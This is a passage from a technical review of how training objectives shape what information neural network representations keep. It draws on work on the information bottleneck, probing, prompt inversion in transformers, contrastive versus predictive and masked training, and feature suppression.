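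Researchers still disagree about how much one can predict from the name of a loss. The origin of the labels now looks like a better guide to the speaker information in a speech network than whether its loss is called "contrastive". But the form of the loss can still matter. Suppose that in one context the target is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and in another, equally common context it is always 0. The average is 0 in both, so a network trained with squared error can merge the two contexts without increasing its error. With the same data and targets, merging them increases a logarithmic loss on the three possible values by 1 bit per prediction. The two losses in the HuBERT experiment are both logarithmic losses over labels, so their similar results are weak evidence about how squared error on pixels compares with a contrastive loss on pairs of images.

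## Whether training removes information or makes it harder to read

When a probe fails to find the speaker's voice in a representation, training may have removed the information or left it in a form the probe cannot use. A stronger probe can recover information that is still present, but by the data processing inequality, no later computation can restore information that is gone. In the toy case, a monitor attached to a network that has lost $B$ can never do better than guess, but a better monitor is worth building if the network still contains $B$ in a form the current monitor cannot use.

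This is the first question on which the three views make different predictions. If the objective selects information as strictly as bottleneck theory says, training should remove whatever the target does not require. If networks with broad objectives converge because they all have to keep nearly everything, training should remove very little. If the training procedure matters most, whether training removes information should depend on details such as the activation function, even when the loss and the targets stay the same.

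### The compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that training removes information at a particular stage. They trained small networks on 12 binary inputs, which form 4,096 equally likely patterns, to predict a label carrying almost 1 bit of information. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and the hidden neurons applied tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Y;Z)$ for each layer during training, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

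The layers gained information about the label during a short fitting phase, and then the estimate of $I(X;Z)$ fell for most of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random sample of the data. Once the error is small, the updates mostly reflect which examples were sampled, so the weights drift at random. They argued that this drift erases detail that isn't needed to predict the label, in which case it would act as the penalty on $I(X;Z)$ that ordinary losses lack. They also believed that compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

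Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested these claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* and found that none of them holds in general. Compression depended mainly on the activation function. It appeared with functions that flatten out at both ends, such as tanh, but not in linear networks or with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the later journal version, they also reproduced the compression with gradients computed from the whole dataset, so random sampling cannot be the cause.

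A single neuron shows why tanh matters. Suppose it receives the inputs 1, 2 and 3 equally often and multiplies them by a weight before applying tanh. With a weight of 0.5, the outputs are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into three different bins, so the estimate is 1.58 bits. If training raises the weight to 3, the outputs become 0.995, 0.99999 and 0.99999997. All three fall into the top bin and the estimate drops to zero, although the outputs still differ. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 3 would output 3, 6 and 9, which are further apart than with a weight of 0.5.

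The choice of bins affects the result for ReLU too. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits the bins to the spread of each layer's activations and reports that fixed-size bins consistently understate compression in ReLU networks.

### What the binned estimates measured

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes a more basic problem for both sides of this dispute. If a network adds no noise and its activation function always increases with its input, as tanh does, then for all but a negligible set of weights it gives different inputs different representations. The representation then identifies the input, so $I(X;Z)$ equals $H(X)$. In the 2017 experiment, that is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, $I(X;Z)$ is infinite. In both cases $I(X;Z)$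 cannot fall, so the reported compression must have come from the estimates.

Making the bins smaller moves the estimate towards 12 bits. With 30 bins per neuron, a layer of two neurons has only 900 possible states, so its estimate cannot exceed 9.8 bits, however much information the layer keeps. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids this problem by studying networks that compute with very low precision, where each neuron actually has few states and $I(X;Z)$ can be calculated exactly. The paper predicts that networks at ordinary precision lose almost no information.

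According to Goldfeld and colleagues, the binned estimate tracks clustering, falling when many inputs crowd into a few bins. They checked this by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron. The noise blurs together inputs whose representations are close, so mutual information becomes sensitive to distance. In the tanh network from 2017, inputs with the same label gathered into tight clusters and the information fell. When they pushed the weight matrices towards being orthonormal, which stopped most neurons from reaching the flat parts of tanh, both the clusters and the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98 per cent without compression and 97 per cent with it. This counts against the idea that compression prevents overfitting, though it is only one comparison on a small task.

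Their results also complicate Saxe and colleagues' explanation, because a linear network and a tiny network with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that never flattens out, compressed too. Flat activation functions are therefore one of several causes of clustering. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits, images of the same digit moved closer together, but two bins per neuron still distinguished nearly all of 10,000 images at every layer and throughout training.

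Later reviews mostly accept this account. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating $I(X;Z)$ in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile", and *To Compress or Not to Compress* treats binning as a measure of geometric compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the drop in the estimate still seems meaningful because the representation has changed in some way.

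A network can still lose particular properties of its input. If a neuron averages two continuous numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve, its output has infinite mutual information with the pair but carries no information about which number was larger. A monitor needs information about one property, which is finite and can fall even when the total does not. The journal version of Saxe and colleagues' paper describes such a case, where hidden layers compress the part of the input that is irrelevant to the task while total information about the input may keep rising. This compression happens during fitting rather than in a separate phase.

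### Compression in large language models

The 2017 method needs too much memory for a large language model, so Conklin and colleagues used a different one, the *soft-entropy estimator*. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Scale each token's representation $z$ to unit length, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
2. Pick 100 reference directions $u_1, \dots, u_{100}$ at random.
3. Give each reference direction a weight according to how closely $z$ points towards it,
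$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,u_i)/\epsilon)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(z,u_j)/\epsilon)},$$
where the temperature $\epsilon$ depends on the width of the model.
4. Average the weights over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same separately for the tokens that share a context $x$, and subtract the average of those entropies, weighted by how common each context is.

Dividing by $\log 100$ and averaging over layers gives a score between 0 and 1 for the whole model.

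Ideally $x$ would be the entire preceding text, but step 5 needs repeats, and most long passages occur only once in any sample. Conklin and colleagues therefore use only the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens, as $x$. They shorten the following text in the same way to estimate $I(Y;Z)$, and include text beyond the next token because it also shapes the representation during training. The estimates come from 10,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long.

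The path of OLMo2 7B during training resembles the one from 2017. Information about both the preceding and the following text rises at first. About when the next-token loss starts to level off, information about the current token begins to fall, while information about the following text holds steady. With wider contexts, both kinds of information fall together, perhaps because the preceding and following text are so similar that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The pattern also held with 50 reference directions and on two other datasets.

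Smaller models generally compressed less, and neither OLMo2 1B nor SmolLM2 1.7B approached the bound. However, the Pythia models showed the opposite pattern. The 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding when training ended. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. Compression therefore seems to depend on model size relative to the amount of data, rather than on size alone.

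The true information bottleneck curve is too hard to compute for natural language, so Conklin and colleagues use the line $I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z)$ as the bound. This line follows from the data processing inequality, and they acknowledge that it is generally looser than the true limit. Suppose $X$ is a fair bit and $Y$ agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. A full copy of $X$ carries 1 bit about $X$ and 0.53 bits about $Y$. Noisier copies have a slightly higher ratio of information about $Y$ to information about $X$, but no representation can have a ratio above 0.64. A model could therefore be well below the line without keeping any unnecessary information about $X$.

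The line is an even less reliable limit when contexts are short. The inequality assumes that a representation is related to later text only through $X$, which is false if $X$ is just the last token. A title a hundred tokens back may have set the topic, and the representation can retain that topic to help predict later text. This increases $I(Y;Z)$ but not the estimate of $I(X;Z)$. Some of the four-token estimates do fall on the wrong side of the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

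Can a falling estimate of this kind show that a model has deleted something? One way to answer is to treat the 100 weights as probabilities and imagine drawing a label from 1 to 100 for each representation. Before rescaling, the estimate for a layer is exactly the mutual information between the context and that label. Since the label depends on the text only through the representation, the representation must carry at least as much information as the label does, apart from sampling error. **The estimate is a lower limit, and a falling lower limit cannot prove deletion.**

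For example, suppose there are two reference directions and two equally common tokens. The first token's representations put weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two directions, and the second token's put 0.1 and 0.9. The estimate is 0.53 bits. If training moves the tokens closer, to weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the first and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, the estimate drops to 0.03 bits. In both cases, anyone who can see the exact weights can always tell which token it is.

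The gap is large in practice. A label with 100 values carries at most 6.6 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 can take up to 16.6. The highest score for the current token among the finished open-weight models was 0.15, or about 1 bit. These models surely retain more than that about the word they are processing, and Conklin and colleagues do not claim to measure the true entropy. Their estimates are better suited to comparing models on the same data. Across 47 models, the ratio of the two quantities had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, so the change in arrangement does seem to be connected to how well models perform.

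### Recovering the exact prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different representations at the last token, so that representation keeps enough information to identify the prompt. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting weights.

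Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token representations as a function of the network's weights. Every component of the network is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different representations with probability one. They also show that a step of gradient descent on the next-token loss cannot map a set of weights with volume to a set without any, so the same is true after any finite number of steps. The result holds for all pairs of prompts at once because a limited context length allows only finitely many pairs.

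In experiments that made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts, no two prompts had the same last-token representation in any layer of the models tested. Two representations counted as equal if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT, which takes the representations at every position in one layer and works from left to right. Given the tokens found so far, it runs the model on candidates for the next one and keeps the candidate whose representation matches. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would take $50{,}000^{20}$. On 100 prompts of that length, including some random strings, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds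 per prompt.

How much this settles depends on what the reader can access and compute. SIPIT needs the model's weights and the representations at all positions, and the representation at each position almost inevitably depends on the token there. Recovering a whole prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to do it efficiently. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, counting a model as invertible if someone can actually find the inverse.

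The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token representation has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes up to 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible sequences than representations, and some sequences must share one. Natural text is much more predictable than arbitrary token sequences, so the limit for realistic prompts is higher.

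More important for the dispute, the theorem holds for a network with random weights as well as for a trained one, whatever the training text was about. Every language model keeps everything in this sense, so the sense is too weak to distinguish one objective from another. The result also does not carry over to encoders for images or sound, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave for future work. These encoders take effectively continuous inputs, and no continuous function can map 150,000 freely varying pixel values to 768 numbers without giving some different images the same output. Such an encoder can delete a property entirely, as the neuron that averages two numbers does.

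### What survives to the output

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked how much irrelevant information reaches the end of a network. They gave three models that process both images and text a picture and a question, such as whether the picture contained a bicycle, and told them to reply in one word. They then used linear probes to try to read other facts about the picture from either the hidden layers or the *logits*, the scores for possible next tokens that a model converts into probabilities. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two facts that none of the questions were about.

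| What the probe reads | Accuracy on whether a person is present | Average error in counting background objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 94% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 50% | 1.78 |
| About 70 logits | 73% | 1.27 |
| About 500 logits | 92% | 0.84 |

The top two logits, which belong to "yes" and "no", reveal little beyond the answer, but a few hundred more reveal almost as much about the presence of a person as the best hidden layer does. The network computes its logits from the last layer, so by the data processing inequality the last layer must contain this information too. This is much stronger evidence than a falling estimate, because a successful probe on new images proves that the information is there, whereas an estimate can be low even when it is. Many commercial services show outside users only the 20 highest logits for each answer. When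 Fedzechkina and colleagues limited the probe in the same way, its accuracy on the person fell to 58 per cent at best.

Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that neither the top logits nor the provisional logits that a method called the tuned lens estimates from each hidden layer behave like an optimal bottleneck. That is right for the question in the prompt, but the models were trained to describe pictures and answer all sorts of questions about them. A defender of the bottleneck view can reply that a person in the photograph is relevant to that broader objective. The researchers make a similar point when they ask what the target of a general-purpose model is.

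### Weak readers and strong readers

Usable information, which counts only what a limited reader can extract, shows how training can compress a representation and lose nothing. Suppose a network stores $B$ along one direction, as $+s$ when $B$ is 1 and $-s$ when it is 0. The mutual information is 1 bit for any $s$ above zero. Now let the reader be a logistic regression whose weight cannot exceed $w$, a crude version of the penalties that engineers usually put on probes. The usable information is

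$$1 - \log_2\!\left(1 + e^{-ws}\right).$$

With $w = 1$ and $s = 5$, the reader gets 0.99 bits. If training shrinks $s$ to 0.1, it gets 0.07 bits. A stronger reader with $w = 100$ still gets more than 0.99 bits from the same representation. The representation has lost no information, but a monitor built with the weaker reader now predicts $B$ with almost no confidence.

The estimate in Conklin and colleagues resembles a very weak reader, since it uses 100 fixed directions that were not chosen for the task. SIPIT is an extremely strong reader because it can rerun the whole model on every guess. The estimate can therefore show heavy compression and SIPIT can achieve perfect recovery on the same network without contradiction.

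Noise can remove information that shrinking had only made harder to read. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 enters after $B$ has shrunk to $s = 0.1$, the best possible reader is right only 54 per cent of the time, and the mutual information falls to about 0.007 bits. At $s = 5$ the same noise would remove almost no information. Rounding can also remove information, though Nikolaou and colleagues still recovered every token of 50 short prompts from models whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits.

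For language models, the strict prediction that training deletes any information not needed for the target looks wrong, or at least unsupported. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that the objective influences how easily a decoder with limited power can extract each property. This still matters a great deal for a monitor, which has limited data and usually can't rerun the model on thousands of guesses.

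### Readable, but a small part of the representation

A linear probe may read a property well even when that property accounts for very little of the representation's variance. In the last example, $B$ has a variance of $s^2 = 0.01$ when $s$ is 0.1. If everything else in the representation has a total variance of 10, $B$ accounts for 0.1 per cent of the whole, but without noise a linear classifier still gets it right every time.

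Shen and colleagues found something close to this when they used their reversed probe, which predicts activations from known features, on the three versions of wav2vec2. In the top layers of the version tuned to identify speakers, the reversed probe explained almost none of the variance without the speaker's identity. Leaving out phonetic features made hardly any difference, although an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the same layers with above-baseline accuracy. The version tuned to recognise speech showed the reverse. A probe could still identify the speaker, but the speaker's identity explained very little of the variance.

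Tuning for one purpose had therefore reduced the other property to a small share of the representation without removing it. The exact shares are less certain than the contrast, because they depend on how richly each set of features describes its property, and the linear regression may miss part of what a feature contributes. A small share also doesn't mean that the network ignores a property, because a later layer can amplify the direction that encodes it.

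A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models the coordinates of shapes in engineering sketches and asked them how two shapes were related, for example as parallel or tangent. Guessing would score about 0.125 on their measure, which averages performance over the eight possible answers. Linear probes on the hidden layers scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers to the same items scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

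The comparison favours the probes, which had thousands of labelled examples while the models had none. Some of the gap also came from the models' bias towards certain answer words, but correcting for it raised their scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380. Shifting the activations in the direction that separates two relations changed the answer to the intended one in at most 7 per cent of cases, no more reliably than shifting them in random directions.

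As a baseline, probes on untrained networks with the same architectures and random weights still scored 0.475 to 0.546 on the relations. On a second task, judging whether a whole sketch had too few or too many constraints, probes scored 0.676 to 0.690 on random networks and 0.718 to 0.739 on trained ones. Most of the performance on this second task did not depend on training, as expected if even a random transformer preserves its input.

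Liang and colleagues closed much of the gap by fine-tuning three of the models on only 400 labelled pairs. The models' own answers then scored between 0.637 and 0.699, slightly better than probes trained on the same pairs. The fine-tuning may have connected existing information to the output, or it may have changed the representations as well. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

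## What contrastive, predictive and reconstruction training keep from the same data

The most direct way to learn how an objective affects a representation is to train the same network on the same data with different objectives. Few experiments do this completely. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues come close in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), using sensor data from people's homes. They also change the positive pairs while keeping the contrastive loss the same, which helps distinguish the first view from the third.

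### Three objectives on the same home records

The records cover 57 people who live alone and 44 shared households, and run for up to 2.7 years. Sensors track movement, steps, sleep, breathing, medication and weight. Each day becomes 48 numbers, such as total movement and the share of it at night. A small network turns a few consecutive days into a representation of 32 numbers.

People have steady habits, so a representation that only identifies the person already predicts their behaviour fairly well. To measure what a representation holds about how someone is doing at the moment, Mahmood and colleagues compare two linear predictions of the next few days. One uses only the person's average $B$ over the first 60 per cent of the record, and the other uses $B$ together with the representation $z$. The score is

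$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{48}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid B, z) - \log p(Y \mid B)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the 48 numbers for the days to come. This is a form of usable information, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A score of 0.1 means roughly that the typical prediction error shrinks by 10 per cent, and a score of zero means that the representation adds nothing to the average.

The contrastive objective treats any two stretches of days from the same person as a positive pair, and stretches from other people as negatives. The predictive objective trains the network to predict the days that follow, and masked reconstruction trains it to fill in hidden parts of the record. The table gives the scores after training on the last 30 days of each training period and after training on the whole period, with the same number of training examples.

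| Training | Single residents, 30 days | Single residents, full record | Households, 30 days | Households, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, any two stretches | 0.097 | 0.020 | 0.096 | 0.017 |
| Contrastive, pairs kept close in time | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| Predictive | 0.198 | 0.230 | 0.177 | 0.191 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.181 | 0.186 |

With more history, ordinary contrastive training lost 80 per cent of this information for single residents and 82 per cent for households. A stronger, nonlinear reader recovered more from every contrastive network, but the losses were still 72 and 79 per cent. Across both readers and both groups, predictive training gained 8 to 20 per cent, while masked reconstruction changed by at most 3 per cent.

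The predictive network was trained on the same task that the score measures, which could have inflated its score. To check this, Mahmood and colleagues removed everything about time in bed from the inputs, the training targets and the personal average, and then tried to predict it. For single residents, the contrastive score fell from 0.20 to about zero as the record grew, while the predictive score rose from 0.57 to 0.64. Masked reconstruction scored highest, at 0.68 and 0.67. Households showed the same pattern, so contrastive training ranks below the other two regardless of the choice of test.

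The comparison still changes more than the loss. The contrastive pairs also change as the data grow, because two stretches from the same person can lie many months apart in a longer record. When the pairs stayed as close together as in the 30-day record, most or all of the decline disappeared, which supports the third view. But even with close pairs, the contrastive network learned little about recent behaviour. On the full record it scored less than half as much as the masked network, and for single residents it scored about the same as an untrained network (0.091).

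### How far apart the paired days are

Another experiment, on daily data, kept the whole record available and changed only the longest gap allowed within a pair. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score from an untrained network with the same architecture.

| Longest gap within a pair | Single residents | Households |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 116% | 107% |
| 4 days | 43% | 40% |
| 16 days | 28% | 13% |
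| 64 days | 12% | 5% |
| No limit | 3% | 7% |

With no limit on the gap, paired days were about eight months apart on average, and the representations kept less than a tenth of the information available from random weights. The small advantage at two days is within the margin of error. The larger number of possible partners under a wider limit cannot explain the loss, because with exactly one partner per example, moving that partner from 2 to 128 days away still cut the score by 83 per cent for single residents and 89 per cent for households.

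Information was lost faster than Mahmood and colleagues expected. They had predicted that the best gap would match the time over which behaviour stays informative. A 20-day-old stretch of history still had about half its predictive value, but the shortest possible gap worked best. The theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues offers a reason, since an encoder that minimises the training loss perfectly must drop anything that ever changes within a pair, even if it changes rarely or slowly.

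Accuracy at identifying the person was roughly flat for gaps of 4 to 128 days, at 52 to 59 per cent for single residents, and rose to 79 per cent only when there was no limit on the gap. Over most of the range, then, the network lost one kind of information without using the freed capacity to identify people better.

### Negatives from the same person

Pairing days that were close in time did not always preserve the information. In a stricter version of the experiment, Mahmood and colleagues held the average gap near 20 days and trained a network with four times as many weights. As the record grew from 30 days to its full length, the larger network's score fell by 33 per cent for single residents and 47 per cent for households, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for the smaller network. In the larger network's representation, days more than six months apart also moved closer together relative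 to the distance between different people, although training had never paired those days.

The contrastive loss pulls together the representations of a person's nearby days and pushes apart those of different people, but it never compares two distant days of the same person, so nothing keeps them distinct. Dividing each person's record into groups and treating days from the person's other groups as negatives fixes this. The model then has to distinguish a person's day in March from their days in October, as well as from other people's days.

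With 30-day groups, the score on the full record rose from 0.094 to 0.147 for single residents and from 0.054 to 0.118 for households, at least as high as after training on 30 days. Accuracy in identifying the person fell only slightly, from 61 to 58 per cent for single residents and from 76 to 73 per cent for households. Random groups worked about as well as consecutive ones, so the benefit comes from the extra negatives and not from dividing the record into meaningful periods. The change did not help on a 30-day record.

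Mahmood and colleagues repeated the test of pair distance on phone data from 199 other people. They chose which measurements to include using an earlier group of participants, before opening the new data. Widening the average gap from 3.2 to 24.6 days reduced the score from 0.0093 to 0.0023, though both scores were tiny, and it fell in all five training runs. With no limit on the gap, the contrastive representation removed 0.14 per cent of the prediction error, compared with 13 per cent for predictive training, 19 per cent for masked reconstruction and 20 per cent for a standard linear compression to the same size. But it identified the right person out of 199 in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for masked reconstruction.

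This replication covers only the distance between pairs. The phone records lasted 60 to 97 days, too short to test properly what happens as records grow. Mahmood and colleagues did not try the repair on these records. All the networks in the study are very small by current standards.

### When one shared feature is enough

When pairs come from distant days, contrastive training loses information that the two days do not share. It can also lose information that they do share, a problem called *feature suppression*. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied this problem by adding an easy clue to ordinary images. In one dataset, they gave each image a random number, encoded in extra binary channels and identical in both altered copies. In another, they laid a handwritten digit over a photograph. An ideal network would learn both the clue and the picture,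 but they found that a few bits of an easy shared clue could suppress or entirely prevent the learning of everything else.

Suppose the network has to pick an image's true partner out of 256 candidates. A network that ignores its input has a loss of 8 bits. If each image carries a random 10-bit number that its partner shares, the 255 wrong candidates will include, on average, only about 0.25 with the same number. A network that reads only this number, and scores matches sharply enough, reduces the loss to about 0.24 bits. Learning to recognise the objects in the photographs could then reduce the loss by at most another 0.24 bits.

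Contrastive training can keep information about several objects in one image. When Chen, Luo and Li placed eight digits of equal size on one canvas, a linear classifier on the contrastive representation recognised single digits with about 99 per cent accuracy. But when the digits differed in size, the larger one suppressed the smaller. Colour competes with object class in the same way, so contrastive training on photographs works much better when the copies of each photograph have randomly shifted colours.

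Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that better optimisation is not guaranteed to solve the problem. With unlimited negatives, the loss reaches its minimum when both members of each pair have the same representation and the representations overall are spread evenly over a sphere. If an image's colour, shape and texture are each spread evenly over a sphere of that size, an encoder can reach the minimum by copying only the colour or only the shape. In the toy case, if positive pairs share both $A$ and $B$ but the representation has room for one bit, keeping $A$ gives the same loss as keeping $B$, but the monitor can read $B$ only if the representation keeps $B$. Von Kügelgen and colleagues could rule this out only because they assumed a representation with as many dimensions as the shared content.

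Robinson and colleagues also observed the conflict in 33 networks that they trained with different settings on images varying in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower contrastive loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the negatives harder to tell apart from the positives improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

They explain the trade-off with a second theorem. If the positive and all the negatives share a feature, that feature cannot help to find the positive, and an encoder that minimises the loss drops it. This also explains how the home-sensing repair works. Days from the same person share an identity, so the network has to use other features to tell them apart. On this theory, using only such negatives would remove the identity, but Mahmood and colleagues also kept days from other people among the negatives.

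Another remedy is to add an objective that needs the missing information. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) argues that contrastive training gets stuck in solutions that discard information but have nearly the lowest possible loss. An added predictive loss is high in these solutions because the prediction requires the discarded information, so it pushes the network out of them. Robinson and colleagues caution that earlier work combining contrastive training with an autoencoder preserved some features by harming others. Their method shifts the representations during training to make the features already in use less helpful, and it reduced feature suppression without this trade-off.

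*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) finds that larger representations also reduce suppression, while irrelevant features make it worse when they are easier to learn. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links suppression to some of CLIP's failures to tell different images apart. It considers an added reconstruction loss too computationally demanding for models of that scale and proposes learning new features in stages instead.

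### Matching views and restoring patches

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods from 2021 for learning from photographs. One was He and colleagues' masked autoencoder, or MAE. The other two, MoCo-v3 and DINO, are *joint-embedding* methods, which train a network to give two altered copies of an image matching representations. MoCo-v3 does this contrastively, while DINO uses no negatives. All three networks had the same transformer architecture and were trained on ImageNet, but the alterations and the rest of the training recipe differed between methods.

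MoCo-v3 and DINO had very similar representations by CKA, except in the last three of their twelve blocks, while MAE differed strongly from both. A joint-embedding method that also hides parts of the image resembled the other joint-embedding methods more than it resembled MAE. Hiding patches therefore seems to matter less than whether the training target is pixels or a representation. Two joint-embedding networks with different architectures were also more alike than a joint-embedding network and an MAE network that shared an architecture.

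Different networks seemed better on different tasks. The table gives results with the networks frozen. Detection scores are average precision, which measures both finding the objects and placing them correctly.

| Test | MAE | MoCo-v3 | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, last layer | 67.7% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Classifying images, all layers | 70.1% | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Detecting objects | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
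| Detecting small objects | 18.7 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Detecting large objects | 39.9 | 40.2 | 40.8 |

A linear classifier did much better on the joint-embedding networks, but MAE was better at locating objects, especially small ones. This is expected from their training targets. Two random crops of one photograph usually show the same kind of object in different positions, so a joint-embedding network can match them without using position. MAE has to restore missing patches, which requires information about what was in each part of the image.

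The detection result depends on the crops used to train DINO. The DINO scores for detection come from a version that Shekhar and colleagues trained without the usual mixture of large and small crops. That version scored below MAE, but the standard version scored above it.

To see what information the representations had lost, Shekhar and colleagues trained a second network to generate images from them. Anything that varies between images generated from the same representation is probably missing from it. The generator produced animals facing either way from the joint-embedding representations, but always facing the same way as in the original from MAE's. Mirroring an image is a common way to make a positive pair, so the joint-embedding networks had lost the direction an animal faces, which was irrelevant to their training objective.

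MAE's representations also lost this information after the model was fine-tuned to classify ImageNet images, and they came to resemble those of the original MoCo-v3. A dog gets the same class label whether it faces left or right, and the positive pairs similarly train the model to ignore the difference, so two quite different losses had a similar effect.

### Text encoders and individual words

Masked language models have to restore the exact missing word, so they need to distinguish between words that mean nearly the same thing. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) tests the effect of adding a less exact target by comparing two encoders with the same architecture, trained on the same Wikipedia text. One learned only to restore hidden words. The other also learned to predict representations of hidden passages, which a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed from the full text. If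 this copy represents "began" and "started" almost identically, the added target hardly distinguishes between them.

Adding that target lowered the accuracy of a probe for word identity by between 5 and 9 percentage points on all five test datasets. On sentences from film reviews, it fell from 75 to 66 per cent. The accuracy of probes for meaning changed by less than one point. These figures come from the method of combining word representations that showed the largest differences between the encoders. Both encoders were also weak, having made only three passes through a modest amount of text, and the combined objective used a different way of hiding text. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the likely direction of the effect than for its size.

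Sentence-embedding models usually undergo contrastive training after their initial training, and the information they lose should depend on the training pairs. Suppose a model learns to match questions with passages on the same subject. "The drug helped within 5 days" and "The drug did not help within 50 days" both match "How well does the drug work?", so the model can give them the same embedding without raising its loss, provided that training never uses one as a negative for the other. If contradictory sentences serve as negatives, the model has to keep the negation. Likewise, it needs to keep word order only if the negatives include sentences with the same words in different roles, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

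A next-token model is less free to discard such details, because whether the drug worked, how long it took and who bit whom all help to predict later text. They also help a masked model fill gaps elsewhere in the passage. These are predictions based on the objectives, and testing them fairly would require training all three kinds of encoder on the same text. They also concern what a model must keep somewhere in its activations, whereas a sentence embedding has to fit everything into a single vector.

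### Which layers lose the most

In these experiments, what training treats as equivalent predicts which information a network discards better than the type of loss does. Chen, Luo and Li found direct support for this when they compared several contrastive losses on the same image pairs. The differences in accuracy were small, and on ImageNet they disappeared once the networks had a deeper *projection head*, a few extra layers that engineers place between the representation and the loss during training and discard afterward.

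The projection head also clearly discards information close to the loss. The representation before the head is much more useful for other tasks than the head's output, as one would expect when the loss compares only the output.

The vision networks of Shekhar and colleagues fit this account. Adding intermediate layers to the classifier's input raised accuracy by up to 2.4 points for MAE and by at most about 0.3 points for the joint-embedding networks. In object detection, intermediate layers helped both kinds of network. MAE's last layer, which feeds a decoder that reconstructs pixels, had thus lost some information about the object's class, while the last layers of the joint-embedding networks had lost some information about its position. The early HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 networks similarly lost information about words and phonemes in their last layers.

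Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, looked for the best layer in 25 public text models on 13 datasets. In masked encoders, the best layer was usually somewhat past the middle. Across all the encoder tests, the last layer was best less than a quarter of the time, and choosing the best layer instead would have improved the score by 3 points on average. The models differed in size, architecture and training data as well as in their objectives, so this is weaker evidence about objectives than the controlled experiments provide.

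Contrastive sentence encoders appeared to be an exception only when Batra and colleagues read a single position, such as the special token at the start that many encoders use to summarise a sentence. The last layer was then often the best, but early layers did best when the researchers averaged over all positions. The benchmarks test topic, sentiment and similarity of meaning, which are close to what sentence-level contrastive training rewards. A last layer can be excellent for those purposes and still have lost a number or a negation that an earlier layer contains.

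Mahmood and colleagues scored only the final 32 numbers, so it is unknown where in the contrastive network the home-sensing information disappeared. An earlier layer may still have held much of the information about the person's recent days that was missing from the output.

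## What tuning on rewards changes inside a language model

Most of the networks compared so far started from random weights, so they had to learn every feature by training on their objective. Reward tuning starts from a language model that already represents grammar, topics and much else. On a strict reading of the bottleneck view, a model rewarded only for correct maths answers should lose information that does not affect the reward, such as the topic of a news story.

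The form of the update gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose that a prompt $x$ reveals the bits $A$ and $B$ from the toy case, and that the starting model answers with two words: $y_1$, which depends on $A$, and $y_2$, which depends on $B$. The reward $r$ depends only on the first word. The average update to the probability of the second word is then

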